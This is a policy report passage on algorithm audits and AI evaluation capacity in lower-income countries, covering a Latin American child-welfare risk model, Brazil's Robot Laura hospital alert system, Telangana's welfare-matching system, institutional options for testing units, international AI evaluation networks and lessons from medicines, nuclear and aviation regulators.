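The total also depends on what one counts. The paper names eight audits, two of them unpublished, but the total passes 30 if one adds every lighter assessment and incomplete attempt it mentions. Five of the eight audits come from Latin America and three from India, the only lower-income country on the list. The Indian audits tested commercial face and speech recognition services rather than government systems. The paper found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

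The percentage of systems audited can't be calculated from these figures, because the inventory of 234 algorithms rarely shows which ones are still in use. But audits would still be rare even if there were twice as many as these figures show.

The paper comes from the nonprofit arm of Eticas, a company that sells audits, and Galdon Clavell, one of its authors, is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. These ties create a commercial interest in the subject, because the paper's main recommendation, that funders should require independent evaluation, would bring work to firms like Eticas. The paper also relies largely on its authors' own audits, including two whose full reports outsiders cannot read.

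Much of what the public knows about these systems comes from reporters, though it makes sense to leave journalism out of a count of audits. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) describes a family database in the state of Haryana that marked living people as dead, and an attendance app that requires rural labourers to submit two selfies a day or lose their pay. Reporters can show that such failures happen but can seldom get the records needed to work out how often.

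### The child-welfare model, from scope to publication

In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a national system in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children for risk. The system produces a monthly list of priority cases for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the audit in enough detail to follow its steps in order.

The audit's scope was bias in the predictive model. The client was the ministry for social and family policy, and the international institution that had paid for the system prompted the audit. Whoever sets an audit's scope determines what the auditors can find. Auditors examining a model for bias, for example, need not check whether the children on the list got any help.

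The funder's involvement gave the auditors unusually broad access to data. In return they signed a confidentiality agreement, so the paper names neither the country nor the institution.

The model used 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census and school, criminal and child protection records. The developers had left out children aged 16 and 17, and children with no information about their parents, when they trained and tested the model, but the system still scored these children every month. Many migrant children had no national identification number, so the records probably included too few of them. The model also gave heavy weight to some very rare facts, such as recorded drug or alcohol abuse by the mother, which appeared in 0.3 per cent of cases. The auditors recommended removing these facts from the model and handling them through explicit rules.

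The auditors next checked the target variable, which is the event that the model learns to predict. The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, although officials described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The auditors tested five possible targets and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best. Separation is a poor substitute for harm, since a badly neglected child whom the agency never finds will not be separated from their family. The model therefore identifies children who resemble the agency's past cases.

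The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure called the area under the ROC curve. This means that if you pick one child who was separated and one who was not, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94 times out of 100. The model ranks children well, but a caseworker can't tell from this score how many alerts will be wrong. About three children in 1,000 were separated. The system suggested alerts for the 5 per cent of children with the highest scores, and this group included 73 per cent of those who were later separated.

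Applied to all 3.9 million children, those figures give this result:

| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,541 | 186,459 | 195,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,159 | 3,701,841 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

Roughly one in 23 alerts would be correct. This is an illustration, because the paper does not report what share of alerts were correct. The real number of alerts was also smaller, since only the pilot municipalities received them. A "wrong" alert here means only that nobody separated the child, who may still have needed help.

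The model does much better than chance. If the offices had picked 195,000 children at random, they would have found about 585 of the 11,700 cases. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of separation inflates the 0.94. More exactly, the measure ignores rarity, so it would be just as high if separation were a hundred times more common and most alerts were right. They are correct that caseworkers should hear instead that the model finds 73 per cent of cases. Caseworkers should also hear that only 4 per cent of alerts are right, since a caseworker who expects most to be right may treat 22 families as suspects for every child the model correctly identifies.

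The auditors compared groups of children using Aequitas, a free toolkit for bias audits. The model rated citizens high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, which is worrying if migrant children face greater danger and the records overlook them. It also rated Indigenous children high-risk more often than others, even though the developers had deliberately left out indigenous status, evidently because other variables carried the same information. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and the auditors concluded that the model in practice detected poverty.

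These are differences in how often the model issues an alert. To learn whether it makes more mistakes about one group, an auditor also needs the share of cases it misses and the share of alerts that are wrong in each group. The auditors recommended further analysis of this kind. Even with these figures, a model that copies the agency's decisions will look accurate for both groups if the agency separates indigenous children more readily than other children in the same circumstances. To check whether it does, the auditor would have to examine a sample of those decisions.

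How an alert affects a family depends on the institution that handles it. If one social worker could assess 200 families a year (an invented figure), following up 195,000 alerts would take 975 social workers a full year. An office without enough staff will visit some families and ignore the rest, and an auditor should ask how it chooses. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that in several of their projects, the most important findings concerned problems such as missing staff and mandates rather than the model.

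Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The auditors do not know whether anyone acted on their recommendations, and they assume the system is still scoring children. Ministries and auditors should agree on the terms of publication before an audit starts. A ministry can reasonably ask for a month to correct errors and for personal data to be removed, but if it can also veto the report, it will be most tempted to do so when the findings are worst.

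### What publication made it possible to check

The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) commissioned Eticas to audit Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse, and published the audit. By 2021 Laura had analysed 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. It uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs, and its developers trained it to predict death in hospital. The audit was second-party, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper also calls it third-party in one place.

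According to the IDB's *Robô Laura* (2021), the auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff, reviewed data protection and analysed 2,874 patient records. They had agreed with the bank to look for bias by sex and age only, so the audit could not find bias by race or income. They examined a 2017 version of the system.

After the auditors removed a few minors from the data, Laura had raised 818 alerts, 398 of them for patients who died, and had missed 23 of the 421 deaths. About half the alerts were false alarms, but nearly 95 per cent of the patients who died had been flagged. That balance is probably sensible in a hospital, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but it would be much harder to defend in child welfare. The cut-off for alerts reflected how many the staff could handle more than it reflected any medical boundary, and patients just above and just below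 it faced nearly the same risk.

The audit's main conclusion was that Laura predicts less well for women aged 18 to 39 and tends to underestimate their risk. Its tables offer little support for the claim that Laura underestimates their risk. Laura missed one of 12 deaths in this group, compared with one of 20 among men of the same age. One fewer missed death among the women, or one more among the men, would reverse the comparison. Among all people under 60, it missed five of 64 deaths in women and three of 80 in men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

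The auditors also cited the alerts for young patients, of which only 11 of 28 were correct for women, compared with 19 of 28 for men. But more false alarms would suggest that Laura overestimates young women's risk. Some of the gap is also expected, because 5.5 per cent of these women died, compared with 14 per cent of the men, and alerts about rarer events are wrong more often.

The suspicion that the system misses a higher share of deaths among women than among men may still be right. If the true rates of missed deaths were 8 per cent for women and 4 per cent for men, auditors would need about 550 deaths in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A system with 8.6 million visits could surely have supplied them. Officials who commission audits should therefore ask how many bad outcomes the data contain for the smallest group that matters, not only how many records there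 are.

Readers can do this arithmetic because the IDB published the counts, but outsiders cannot do it for the child-welfare model. Publication informs the public and exposes the auditors' mistakes, so it is worth insisting on even when the auditors are good.

### Thirteen lighter assessments

Shorter assessments are an alternative to full audits. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas carried out thirteen of them in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific with FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ. The systems assessed included a landslide warning tool in Rwanda, a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya and a program in Uganda that estimates coffee yields from photographs.

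Each team answered a preliminary survey, agreed on the scope, shared its documents, data or code, and discussed the risks with the assessors and local experts. It then received a report covering bias, privacy, reliability, governance, and security and misuse. Most of the systems were at an early stage, so the problems were easy to fix. The assessors advised the Ugandan coffee team to balance the numbers of men and women in its training data and to remove farmers' identities before releasing any records.

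One service examined gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its team had carefully checked the answers against trusted sources. But the service had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a message or document, and no plan for handling AI incidents. Several organisations supplied the data, the model and the service, so it was unclear who had to act if the advice was wrong.

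Galdon Clavell and Magaard rightly do not count these assessments as audits, because developers volunteered for them and finding a risk in a young system is different from measuring harm in one that millions of people depend on. The paper gives no figures for how many of the recommendations the teams adopted, but it reports that a team that adopted them all would get no certificate, no advantage in public tenders and no easier funding. Still, a ministry with a dozen pilot projects and little money could sensibly begin with these assessments and save full audits for systems that decide who gets food, care or cash. GIZ and Eticas have published the method for anyone to use.

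### An audit that could not get started

The government of the Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check whether people qualify for welfare. It links each person's records across databases of pensions, land, electricity, vehicles and ration cards. Names and addresses vary between databases, so software scores how similar two records are and links them if the score passes a threshold. Amnesty International (2024) explains that a low threshold catches more fraud but also wrongly links more people. A poor woman can lose her food ration if the software wrongly links her to a car owner's record.

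An Al Jazeera investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes how Maher Bee was refused subsidised food because an algorithm tagged her family as car owners. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that Telangana wrongly denied food to more than 15,000 people. It adds that officials trusted the algorithm over one widow and, when they accepted the error, found another reason to refuse her. Telangana's information technology secretary told Al Jazeera that in-person checks had been opaque and corrupt, and that the new system was transparent and accountable. The old checks may well have been opaque and corrupt, which would justify replacing them, but that is no evidence that the new ones are accurate.

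Amnesty reports that its researchers expected the state to withhold the real system, so they planned to test EntityMatch, the general product on which the supplier, Posidex, had built it. They would have submitted invented records and studied which ones the software linked. Journalists' requests under India's Right to Information Act had revealed how the state's data were structured, which helped the researchers design the records. They gave up after a year's work because the software cost too much. They could not get the code under the Act either, because public agencies had relied on its exemption for trade secrets. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give a simpler account, writing that the system's owners denied Amnesty access.

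Even a successful test would not have shown how many households wrongly lost their rations, because the state's version may use a different threshold from the standard product and many of the errors may come from bad data. A survey of households that had lost rations would have measured this more directly, although only the state has the full list to sample from. Where outcome data are available, outsiders can learn a great deal without testing any software. The research group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under the national rural employment scheme and documented delays and rejections by caste.

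A legal right to records may also achieve little by itself. A reporter covering Indian welfare algorithms writes for the Pulitzer Center that an appeals authority ordered an official to hand over files, but they never arrived. In Telangana, South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop illegal unified card plan* reports that campaigners are still demanding an audit of Samagra Vedika and want the state to stop using it until a law governs it.

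### Who can order an audit

Amnesty had skilled people and a year to spend, but nobody had to answer its questions. Four kinds of institution can usually do better.

A regulator can require audits if a statute gives it that power. None of the cases that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe from the five regions began this way, and most developing countries have no AI law that requires assurance. The best-known example is New York City, which has required an annual bias audit of hiring software since 2023. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5 per cent of the employers covered published an audit, and that those who did disclosed acceptable results. The law requires average outcomes by group, so software can pass and still fail particular people at a particular stage. A country that copies the law should at least require employers to publish their audits in one place and assign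 someone to find those who don't comply.

Courts can compel a government to produce evidence that it would not give campaigners. In Buenos Aires, two civil society organisations challenged a facial recognition system that the police could legally use only to look for listed fugitives. In 2022, technical experts appointed in the case found that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. This misuse was their most important finding, and a test of the software's accuracy would not have uncovered it. A judge declared the system unconstitutional. However, a court can act only after someone sues, and it examines only the question in the lawsuit.

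A supreme audit institution is the state body that audits the government's spending and performance. Nearly every country has one, usually with a legal right to see ministries' records and a duty to report to parliament. The Netherlands Court of Audit used these powers in 2022 to examine nine government algorithms, and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. Galdon Clavell and Magaard list no such audit from the regions they cover.

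National audit institutions in these countries are interested in AI. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) has surveyed how federal bodies use it and, by its own account, has taken part in debates on regulating AI in the public sector. In March 2023, India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) called for frameworks and detailed checklists for auditing AI, The Hindu reported. But much of the effort has gone into using AI to audit other things. The CAG's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Framework* (2025) has this aim, and the TCU has built an AI assistant whose code it has shared with more than 160 public agencies.

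For many lower-income countries, the national audit office may be the best place to start. It already has independence, legal powers and staff who know how to trace records, so it would mainly need to hire or borrow a few statisticians. However, its powers may not extend beyond the ministry, so if the supplier holds the records, auditors can see them only if the contract or the law allows it.

Funders can order an audit without a statute, as the child-welfare and Laura cases show. They have money and a contract, and a government that wants the next loan will usually cooperate. The IDB says Laura's developers took part voluntarily, and argues that audits should now be required for systems that directly affect people's wellbeing. But a funder also has its own reputation to protect, and may not want to publish bad news about a project it paid for.

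University researchers and campaigners have no special powers to inspect an AI system, but they can audit it if enough about it is public. For example, one model predicted teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta. A team at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed it from its published method and found contaminated training data and a biased database.

### Is the shortage one of demand or of skill?

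Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody with power over these systems requires audits and pays for them. In their view "capacity follows funded demand", so auditors would appear if funders insisted on audits. If they are right, donors waste money when they train auditors before there is any work for them.

Their own experience supports part of this. Small teams did all their audits and assessments on modest budgets, and each one happened because a funder chose to pay for it. A Chilean case also fits. Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms* recounts how GobLab, a public innovation lab at Adolfo Ibáñez University, sought funding from the IDB's innovation arm when it launched a project on fair algorithms in 2020, beginning with public procurement. GobLab has assessed more than a dozen government models for bias and transparency since 2021. The examples of Brazil's and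 India's audit institutions also support this, since both have found people to work on AI but have mostly given them other tasks.

Practitioners elsewhere also describe a skills shortage. Partnership on AI interviewed 20 of them in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. It reports that the necessary mix of machine learning, statistics, law and social science is far rarer in developing countries than in rich ones, that training is often too expensive, and that trained people leave for better pay. Certification bodies lack the staff to take on AI. Twenty interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and practitioners have some reason to stress how rare their skills are.

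The same interviews also support Galdon Clavell and Magaard's argument. Partnership on AI finds little regulation that requires assurance and little commercial demand for it. One interviewee said that mainly companies with international clients buy it, because of rich-country rules such as the EU's AI Act. Lack of money also explains some of the skill shortage, because an auditor who could earn a decent living at home would have less reason to emigrate.

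The evidence that audits are cheap and feasible comes from a firm that, according to the paper, has done several hundred audits and assessments. This shows that experienced specialists can work in these countries on a small budget, but not that a new team in Malawi or Laos could do the same next year. Even specialists can make mistakes, as in the Laura audit, where they drew a firm conclusion from a handful of deaths.

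The paper's historical comparisons have a similar gap. In 2005, medical journals made registration a condition of publishing clinical trials, and the number of registered trials tripled within two years. But the researchers already existed and only had to fill in a form. Environmental assessment is a closer parallel, because lenders' rules helped create a profession that many countries had lacked. The paper doesn't say how long that took or how good the early assessments were.

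Other obstacles fit neither explanation. Amnesty had the skill and the will to audit Samagra Vedika but lacked access. Partnership on AI describes a Kenyan research organisation that had to use difficult and expensive privacy techniques to assess AI safety because data protection laws ruled out simpler ones. Galdon Clavell and Magaard could reply that they mean demand from someone with the power to insist, which would have solved Amnesty's problem. But then their claim is about authority as much as money, and more grants would not be enough. Elsewhere in the paper, they call state capacity the "binding constraint", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the gap is not fundamentally a capacity problem.

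Missing demand seems the better explanation for countries that already have statisticians, universities and a working audit office, such as India or Kenya. If these countries ordered audits of their three most important public systems, they would probably find people able to do them within a year or two. A country with very few such people would at first have to rely mostly on foreign firms. Their audits could still protect families from a bad welfare model, but local auditors would learn the work only if the contract gave them a real part in it.

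An official can find out fairly cheaply whether a country lacks demand for audits or people who can do them by inviting bids for one audit, with the budget, access to data and right to publish already settled. If several competent local teams apply, the country was short of demand. If none do, it also needs to train people, and it will have a much better idea of what to train them for.

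## Setting up institutions and sharing work between countries

A country can get one audit by inviting bids, but the welfare model will change after the auditors leave, and another ministry will soon buy a new system. An institution has to keep the list of systems up to date, run or commission tests every year, and store the test questions where developers cannot train on them. It could be a national AI safety institute, a unit inside an existing regulator, a regional centre that several countries share, or a network of universities.

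### What each choice costs and can do

The table compares the four for a lower-middle-income country of a few million people. The figures are rough guesses. They assume a tester costs $25,000 a year with overheads, or $40,000 at a regional centre, which has to attract people from abroad.

| Choice | Cost to the country per year | Staff | Authority | Time to first results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National safety institute | About $1 million | 25 | None, unless a law grants it | Two or three years |
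| Unit in an existing regulator | About $200,000, including eight tests | 6 | The regulator's own powers | Under a year |
| Regional centre with eight members | About $125,000, including one person at home | 15 for the whole region | Only what the members delegate | Several years, since governments must first agree on terms |
| Network of five universities | About $150,000 | Part-time lecturers and graduate students | None | A few months |

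For most small countries, the unit is probably the best place to start, because legal powers take longer to create than technical skills do. But the unit is limited by its regulator's remit. A data protection office can check whether the hospital triage tool handles patients' records lawfully, but it may have no power to act if the tool misses emergencies. The testers may therefore have to work for several regulators in turn.

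Kenya is the only lower-income member of the international network of safety institutes, and it has not yet decided who will oversee AI at home. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* describes the competing plans. A Senate bill would create an AI commissioner, while the ICT ministry's draft policy proposes its own governance structures. In July 2026, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner published draft guidance on how the existing data protection law applies to AI. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in December a Senate committee advised against proceeding with the bill. The ministry expects to begin work on its own bill in January 2027, so a new regulator is unlikely to test anything before 2028.

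Funding is also uncertain. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the cost of Kenya's five-year AI strategy at about $1.18 billion. But according to Kahawatungu's *Kenya Plans AI Law in 2027 as MPs Raise Concerns Over Misinformation*, the ministry told parliament that the 2026/27 budget contains no specific funding for developing or regulating AI. The strategy covers infrastructure, research and training as well as governance. A unit of six testers would cost less than a thousandth of the strategy's average yearly cost. There seem to be no public figures for the staff or budget of Kenya's own evaluation body.

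The data protection office, meanwhile, already has legal powers and has used them against a foreign company. In May 2023 it told the company behind Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency, to stop collecting the data. The company kept scanning until the government suspended the project that August. A testing unit in this office would have legal powers from the start, but it would evidently have some trouble getting foreign companies to comply.

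India announced a safety institute in January 2025 and set it up as a hub that shares work among universities and other partners. Partnership on AI puts India's initial allocation for trust and safety at roughly $2 million and Brazil's at $7 million. In 2025 the American institute received $82 million, the British one $65 million, the EU's $51 million and Canada's $36.5 million. The comparison is loose, because an initial allocation is not an annual budget and researchers cost less in India than in Britain. Even so, Britain's funding comes to about 95 cents per person and India's to about a seventh of a cent. India's $2 million is far too little to study frontier models in depth, but it would pay for more than 300 tests like the health ministry's $6,000 one.

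Southeast Asian countries work together on AI safety without a regional laboratory. The members of ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental association, have agreed on a guide to AI governance that recommends rigorous testing and includes a template for assessing risks. Singapore has done much of the practical work. Its government ran a red-teaming challenge for the Asia-Pacific region, and the national programme AI Singapore built SEA-HELM, a benchmark in several Southeast Asian languages. Poorer neighbours can use these tools for free, which works well if Singapore's choice of languages and risks suits them.

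Universities and civil society groups can start quickly and often know the languages best. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) summarises an event where Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained how a chatbot could fail to recognise that a woman was in labour. In some local languages, the phrase for "her waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water". A lecturer's paper about this is useful, but journals rarely publish the same test again the next year. If a regulator needs yearly results, it will have to pay for them. It will also have to act on them, because a university can't order anyone to fix a chatbot.

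### What practitioners say gets in their way

Partnership on AI interviewed 20 practitioners from civil society, assurance firms and universities. The interviews documented the shortage of skilled auditors and also help to show the obstacles a new institution would face.

Many of them called the lack of computing power a major obstacle, and there is good evidence of a shortage. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI. Partnership on AI gives the example of HELM, a Stanford evaluation that compared 30 models on 42 types of task. It cost $38,001 in fees for closed models and took about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. At $2.50 an hour, the GPU time would add nearly $49,000.

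But a regulator seldom needs to compare 30 models. The health ministry's test in five languages would cost $86 in model fees, and its own officials could run it on a laptop. Partnership on AI also suggests four to eight powerful GPUs for evaluating medium to large models, citing the MLPerf benchmarks, but these mainly measure how fast computers train and run models, so they are a poor guide to the hardware a safety test requires. A country short of computing power can still test a chatbot, although it can't study the internals of the largest open-weight models.

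Incentives are a more serious problem. Partnership on AI finds that many policymakers in the Global South see regulation as an obstacle to innovation, and that governments facing hunger or ethnic violence deal with those first. Companies have little reason to fill the gap. Amir Banifatemi, responsible for AI ethics at the technology firm Cognizant, said at the event Digital Watch covered that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A new institute without legal powers would not change that, however good its tests were.

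Standards could also do harm if countries adopt them too eagerly. Partnership on AI warns that very technical standards can exclude methods such as interviewing the people a system affects. A country that requires internationally recognised credentials may put its own auditors out of business, since many of them learned the work in less conventional ways. A regulator could accept a record of published tests instead of a foreign certificate. Interviewees also said that public research funders often undervalue ethics, law and the social sciences, which suggests that a new unit should reserve posts for specialists in these fields from the start.

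Foreign law can block access to evidence. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally prevents companies from giving the contents of users' communications to foreign authorities unless a treaty or special agreement allows it. This gives the health ministry another reason to require the local firm to keep its own logs of the chatbot's conversations.

Partnership on AI also raises the fear of diplomatic backlash. The EU's AI Act met with threats of tariffs, and most developing countries have less leverage than the EU, particularly if they depend on foreign aid. The organisation presents this as its own reasoning, not its interviewees', and gives no example of a poor country that suffered retaliation over an AI rule. The fear is still reasonable, but a government can reduce the risk by how it designs the rule. Requiring any chatbot in a public clinic to pass a test in the clinic's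 languages, which applies equally to local and foreign firms, would be much less provocative than demanding that American developers hand over training records. Eight countries that adopted the clinic rule together would also be harder to single out.

### What the international bodies do about evaluation

Several international bodies now offer help, but they have done very different amounts of evaluation.

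| Body | Who takes part | Evaluation work reported | Announced or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and guidance for evaluators | More guidance, especially on AI agents |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research and civil society groups | None at its launch in February 2026 | Five projects, including language benchmarks |
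| UN network of AI capacity-building centres | Institutions from 14 countries | None by February 2026, though members offer training | Blueprints for new centres |
| ITU's AI for Good Lab | Ten pilot countries so far | Testing environments, but no published results | Shared data, computing and readiness assessments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatory countries | None at its launch in July 2026 | Technology transfer and development |

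The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China have their own institutes or agencies but are not members.

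Besides its joint tests in ten languages, the network has mainly produced agreement on methods. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British institute AISI, lists eight points on which members agree. For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the network's first guidance document, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. The French institute has added advice for teams with little money, which a six-person unit could follow without joining any network. It suggests finding out which decision the test will inform, then starting with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

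Membership of the network brings Kenya expertise and a voice, but it doesn't oblige the other members to pay for Kenyan testers or get them access to models. Members also have national interests. The US member, a centre within the standards agency NIST, promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched at the New Delhi summit. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps. They planned five projects for the first year: benchmarks in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, procurement guidance, better evaluation methods, and tests of whether health information tools serve clinicians. The procurement guidance could matter most to regulators, because a ministry can require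 tests in its contracts long before parliament passes an AI law.

Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the UN network, the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Fourteen countries have nominated institutions: six in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa), plus Brazil, China, India, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. They have adopted a framework for cooperation, and each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide to the others. An official could ask for evaluation to be included on the sheet.

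The most concrete result that members reported was a Saudi programme that teaches women about AI. It has 29,000 registrations and 6,000 graduates from 86 countries. The organisers give a completion rate of 89 per cent, which must exclude most registrants, since 6,000 is 21 per cent of 29,000. The course takes 26 hours and ends with an entry-level Microsoft certificate. It may be a very good introduction, but it is too short to teach anyone to audit a welfare model.

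The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, announced its AI for Good Lab in July 2026. WAM (2026) reports that the lab will support national policy, skills and public infrastructure, and will give countries data, computing and models in "sandboxes", where they can try out systems before using them. It builds on sandbox activities in Cameroon, India, Mozambique, Nepal, Peru, Tanzania, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan, Zambia and Zimbabwe. A sandbox could be a good place to test a chatbot. But the lab aims to help countries move from pilot projects to wide use, so a regulator should make sure that someone other than the project's promoters decides whether the chatbot passes.

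China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai the same month. According to Mills, most of its signatories are low- and middle-income countries, and it emphasizes technology transfer and development, whereas the West emphasizes safety and rights. Members that receive Chinese models through the organization will still have to test them in their own languages, and could reasonably ask for test records as part of the transfer.

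Kenya's recent agreements are also still promises. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya is working on a declaration on AI safety with Australia, the United Kingdom and others. In September, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic that names safety and evaluation as an area of cooperation. iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) notes that neither side announced any money, computing, tools or timetable. Days before the signing, Anthropic had disclosed that someone in Kenya was using its model to write batches of 50 political posts before the 2027 election. Only the developer could easily have seen this, so it would be useful to negotiate prompt, private warnings to Kenyan authorities in such cases.

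These bodies compete for the same few experts. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras sits on the UN's scientific panel, and his university belongs to both the Global South Network and the UN network of centres. At the New Delhi launch, he pointed out that several safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. A small country should probably join one network that tests its languages and turn down most invitations to join others.

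### How medicines regulators share the work

Medicines regulators have decades of experience with reliance on each other's work. The World Health Organization began prequalifying medicines in 2001, at first mainly so that UN agencies could buy reliable drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Since 2012 national regulators have been able to use its work through a collaborative procedure:

1. The manufacturer sends WHO data on the medicine's quality and, for a generic, on whether the body absorbs it like the original.
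2. WHO's assessors, many of whom work for national regulators, review the data, and inspectors check the factory.
3. If the medicine passes, WHO adds it to a public list.
4. The manufacturer applies to a national regulator and allows WHO to share its full reports in confidence.
5. The regulator confirms that the product is the same one and makes its own decision, normally within 90 days.

A full national review can easily take a year or more. The regulator saves most of that time and keeps its authority to refuse the medicine. Its staff also see the reasoning behind WHO's decision, so they can learn from the reports and notice anything that matters locally.

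Regulators can also divide the work among themselves. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing medicines jointly in 2013 under the name ZaZiBoNa, and other southern African countries have since joined. A manufacturer applies to several of the countries. Assessors from one country review the application, assessors from another check that review, and assessors from all the countries then meet to agree on questions and a recommendation. Each country decides for itself whether to register the medicine.

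Suppose manufacturers apply to all four founders for the same 12 medicines. Working alone, each regulator would do 12 reviews, making 48 in total. If they share the work and each medicine gets one review and one check, they do 24 tasks in total, or six each. They also learn from one another at the meetings. But the countries take different lengths of time to act on a joint recommendation, so patients in one may wait much longer than their neighbours for the same medicine.

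Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could test a Swahili health chatbot in the same way. Kenyan testers would write the questions and run the full test, and Tanzanian and Ugandan nurses would each regrade 100 replies to see whether local usage or guidelines change the marks. Each health ministry would then decide whether to use the chatbot. On the earlier estimates, three separate tests of 432 prompts would cost about $3,600, compared with $1,400 for the shared one. The $2,200 saved may be less than the cost of flying the testers to a meeting. Sharing is more valuable for full audits and tests of AI agents, which cost far more, and in countries where only two or three people can run any test.

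### What the nuclear and aviation agencies add

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is best known for inspecting nuclear sites, but it also runs a technical cooperation programme in about 150 countries and territories. The programme provides equipment, fellowships and visiting experts, for example to help a country set up a radiation safety regulator or a cancer clinic. Member states fund it mainly through voluntary contributions.

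One of the IAEA's simplest services would suit AI well. Since 1969 the agency and WHO have posted small radiation detectors to hospitals that treat cancer. Each hospital exposes the detector to what it believes is a set dose and posts it back to a laboratory, which measures the dose it actually received. In the early years, about half of the hospitals were within 5 per cent of the intended dose. Nearly all are today, though some of the improvement surely comes from better machines. An AI evaluation body could likewise send 100 chatbot replies with known faults to every national team and see how many each team catches. A ministry would then know how far it could trust its own graders, or those of a neighbouring country.

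The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) also provides experts and equipment, and the recipient governments pay for most of this. Since 1999 it has audited governments as well, checking whether they have aviation laws, trained inspectors and a working licensing system, and it publishes the results. Poor scores can have consequences, because the United States and the EU restrict airlines from countries whose oversight they consider inadequate, whereas countries with poor oversight of chatbots face no comparable penalty.

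Small states often share aviation inspectors. In 2007, the East African Community set up a joint safety oversight agency that helps member states harmonise their rules and lend each other inspectors, while each state remains legally responsible for its own aviation. This is probably the best model for a regional AI centre, because no parliament has to hand its powers to a foreign body.

Aviation also shows the risk of relying on another country's regulator. Most countries accepted the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. They could do this without being able to certify an airliner themselves, because they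 had the legal power to ground one and officials willing to use it.

### Where AI does not fit the precedents

An AI test result may be out of date before a second country reads it. The developer can quickly change a model without renaming it, and a local firm can change a chatbot built on it by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions. An approved medicine, by contrast, keeps the same recipe, and its manufacturer generally has to report significant changes and get permission for them.

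Medicines regulators also agree on what counts as a pass. For most generics, the 90 per cent confidence interval for absorption relative to the original must lie between 80 and 125 per cent. There is no agreed equivalent for a chatbot's advice on malaria, so two honest regulators could reach opposite decisions from the same results. Members of the measurement network still list how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to models, as an open question.

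Getting access to AI systems for inspection is the hardest problem. Drug companies open their factories to inspectors because they can't legally sell the medicine otherwise, and airlines need permission to fly. A general chatbot reaches people over the internet without anyone's approval, so its developer has little to gain from an inspection. Regulators have more influence over systems that a government buys, so reliance on AI tests should probably start with those systems.

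Differences in local conditions are easier to deal with, because medicines regulators already handle similar ones. Countries with hot, humid climates commonly ask for evidence that a drug survives storage at 30°C and 75 per cent humidity. A regulator that relies on foreign AI testing can similarly ask for results from tests that are in its patients' language and include the translation step.

A reliance agreement for AI could handle much of the rest with a few terms:

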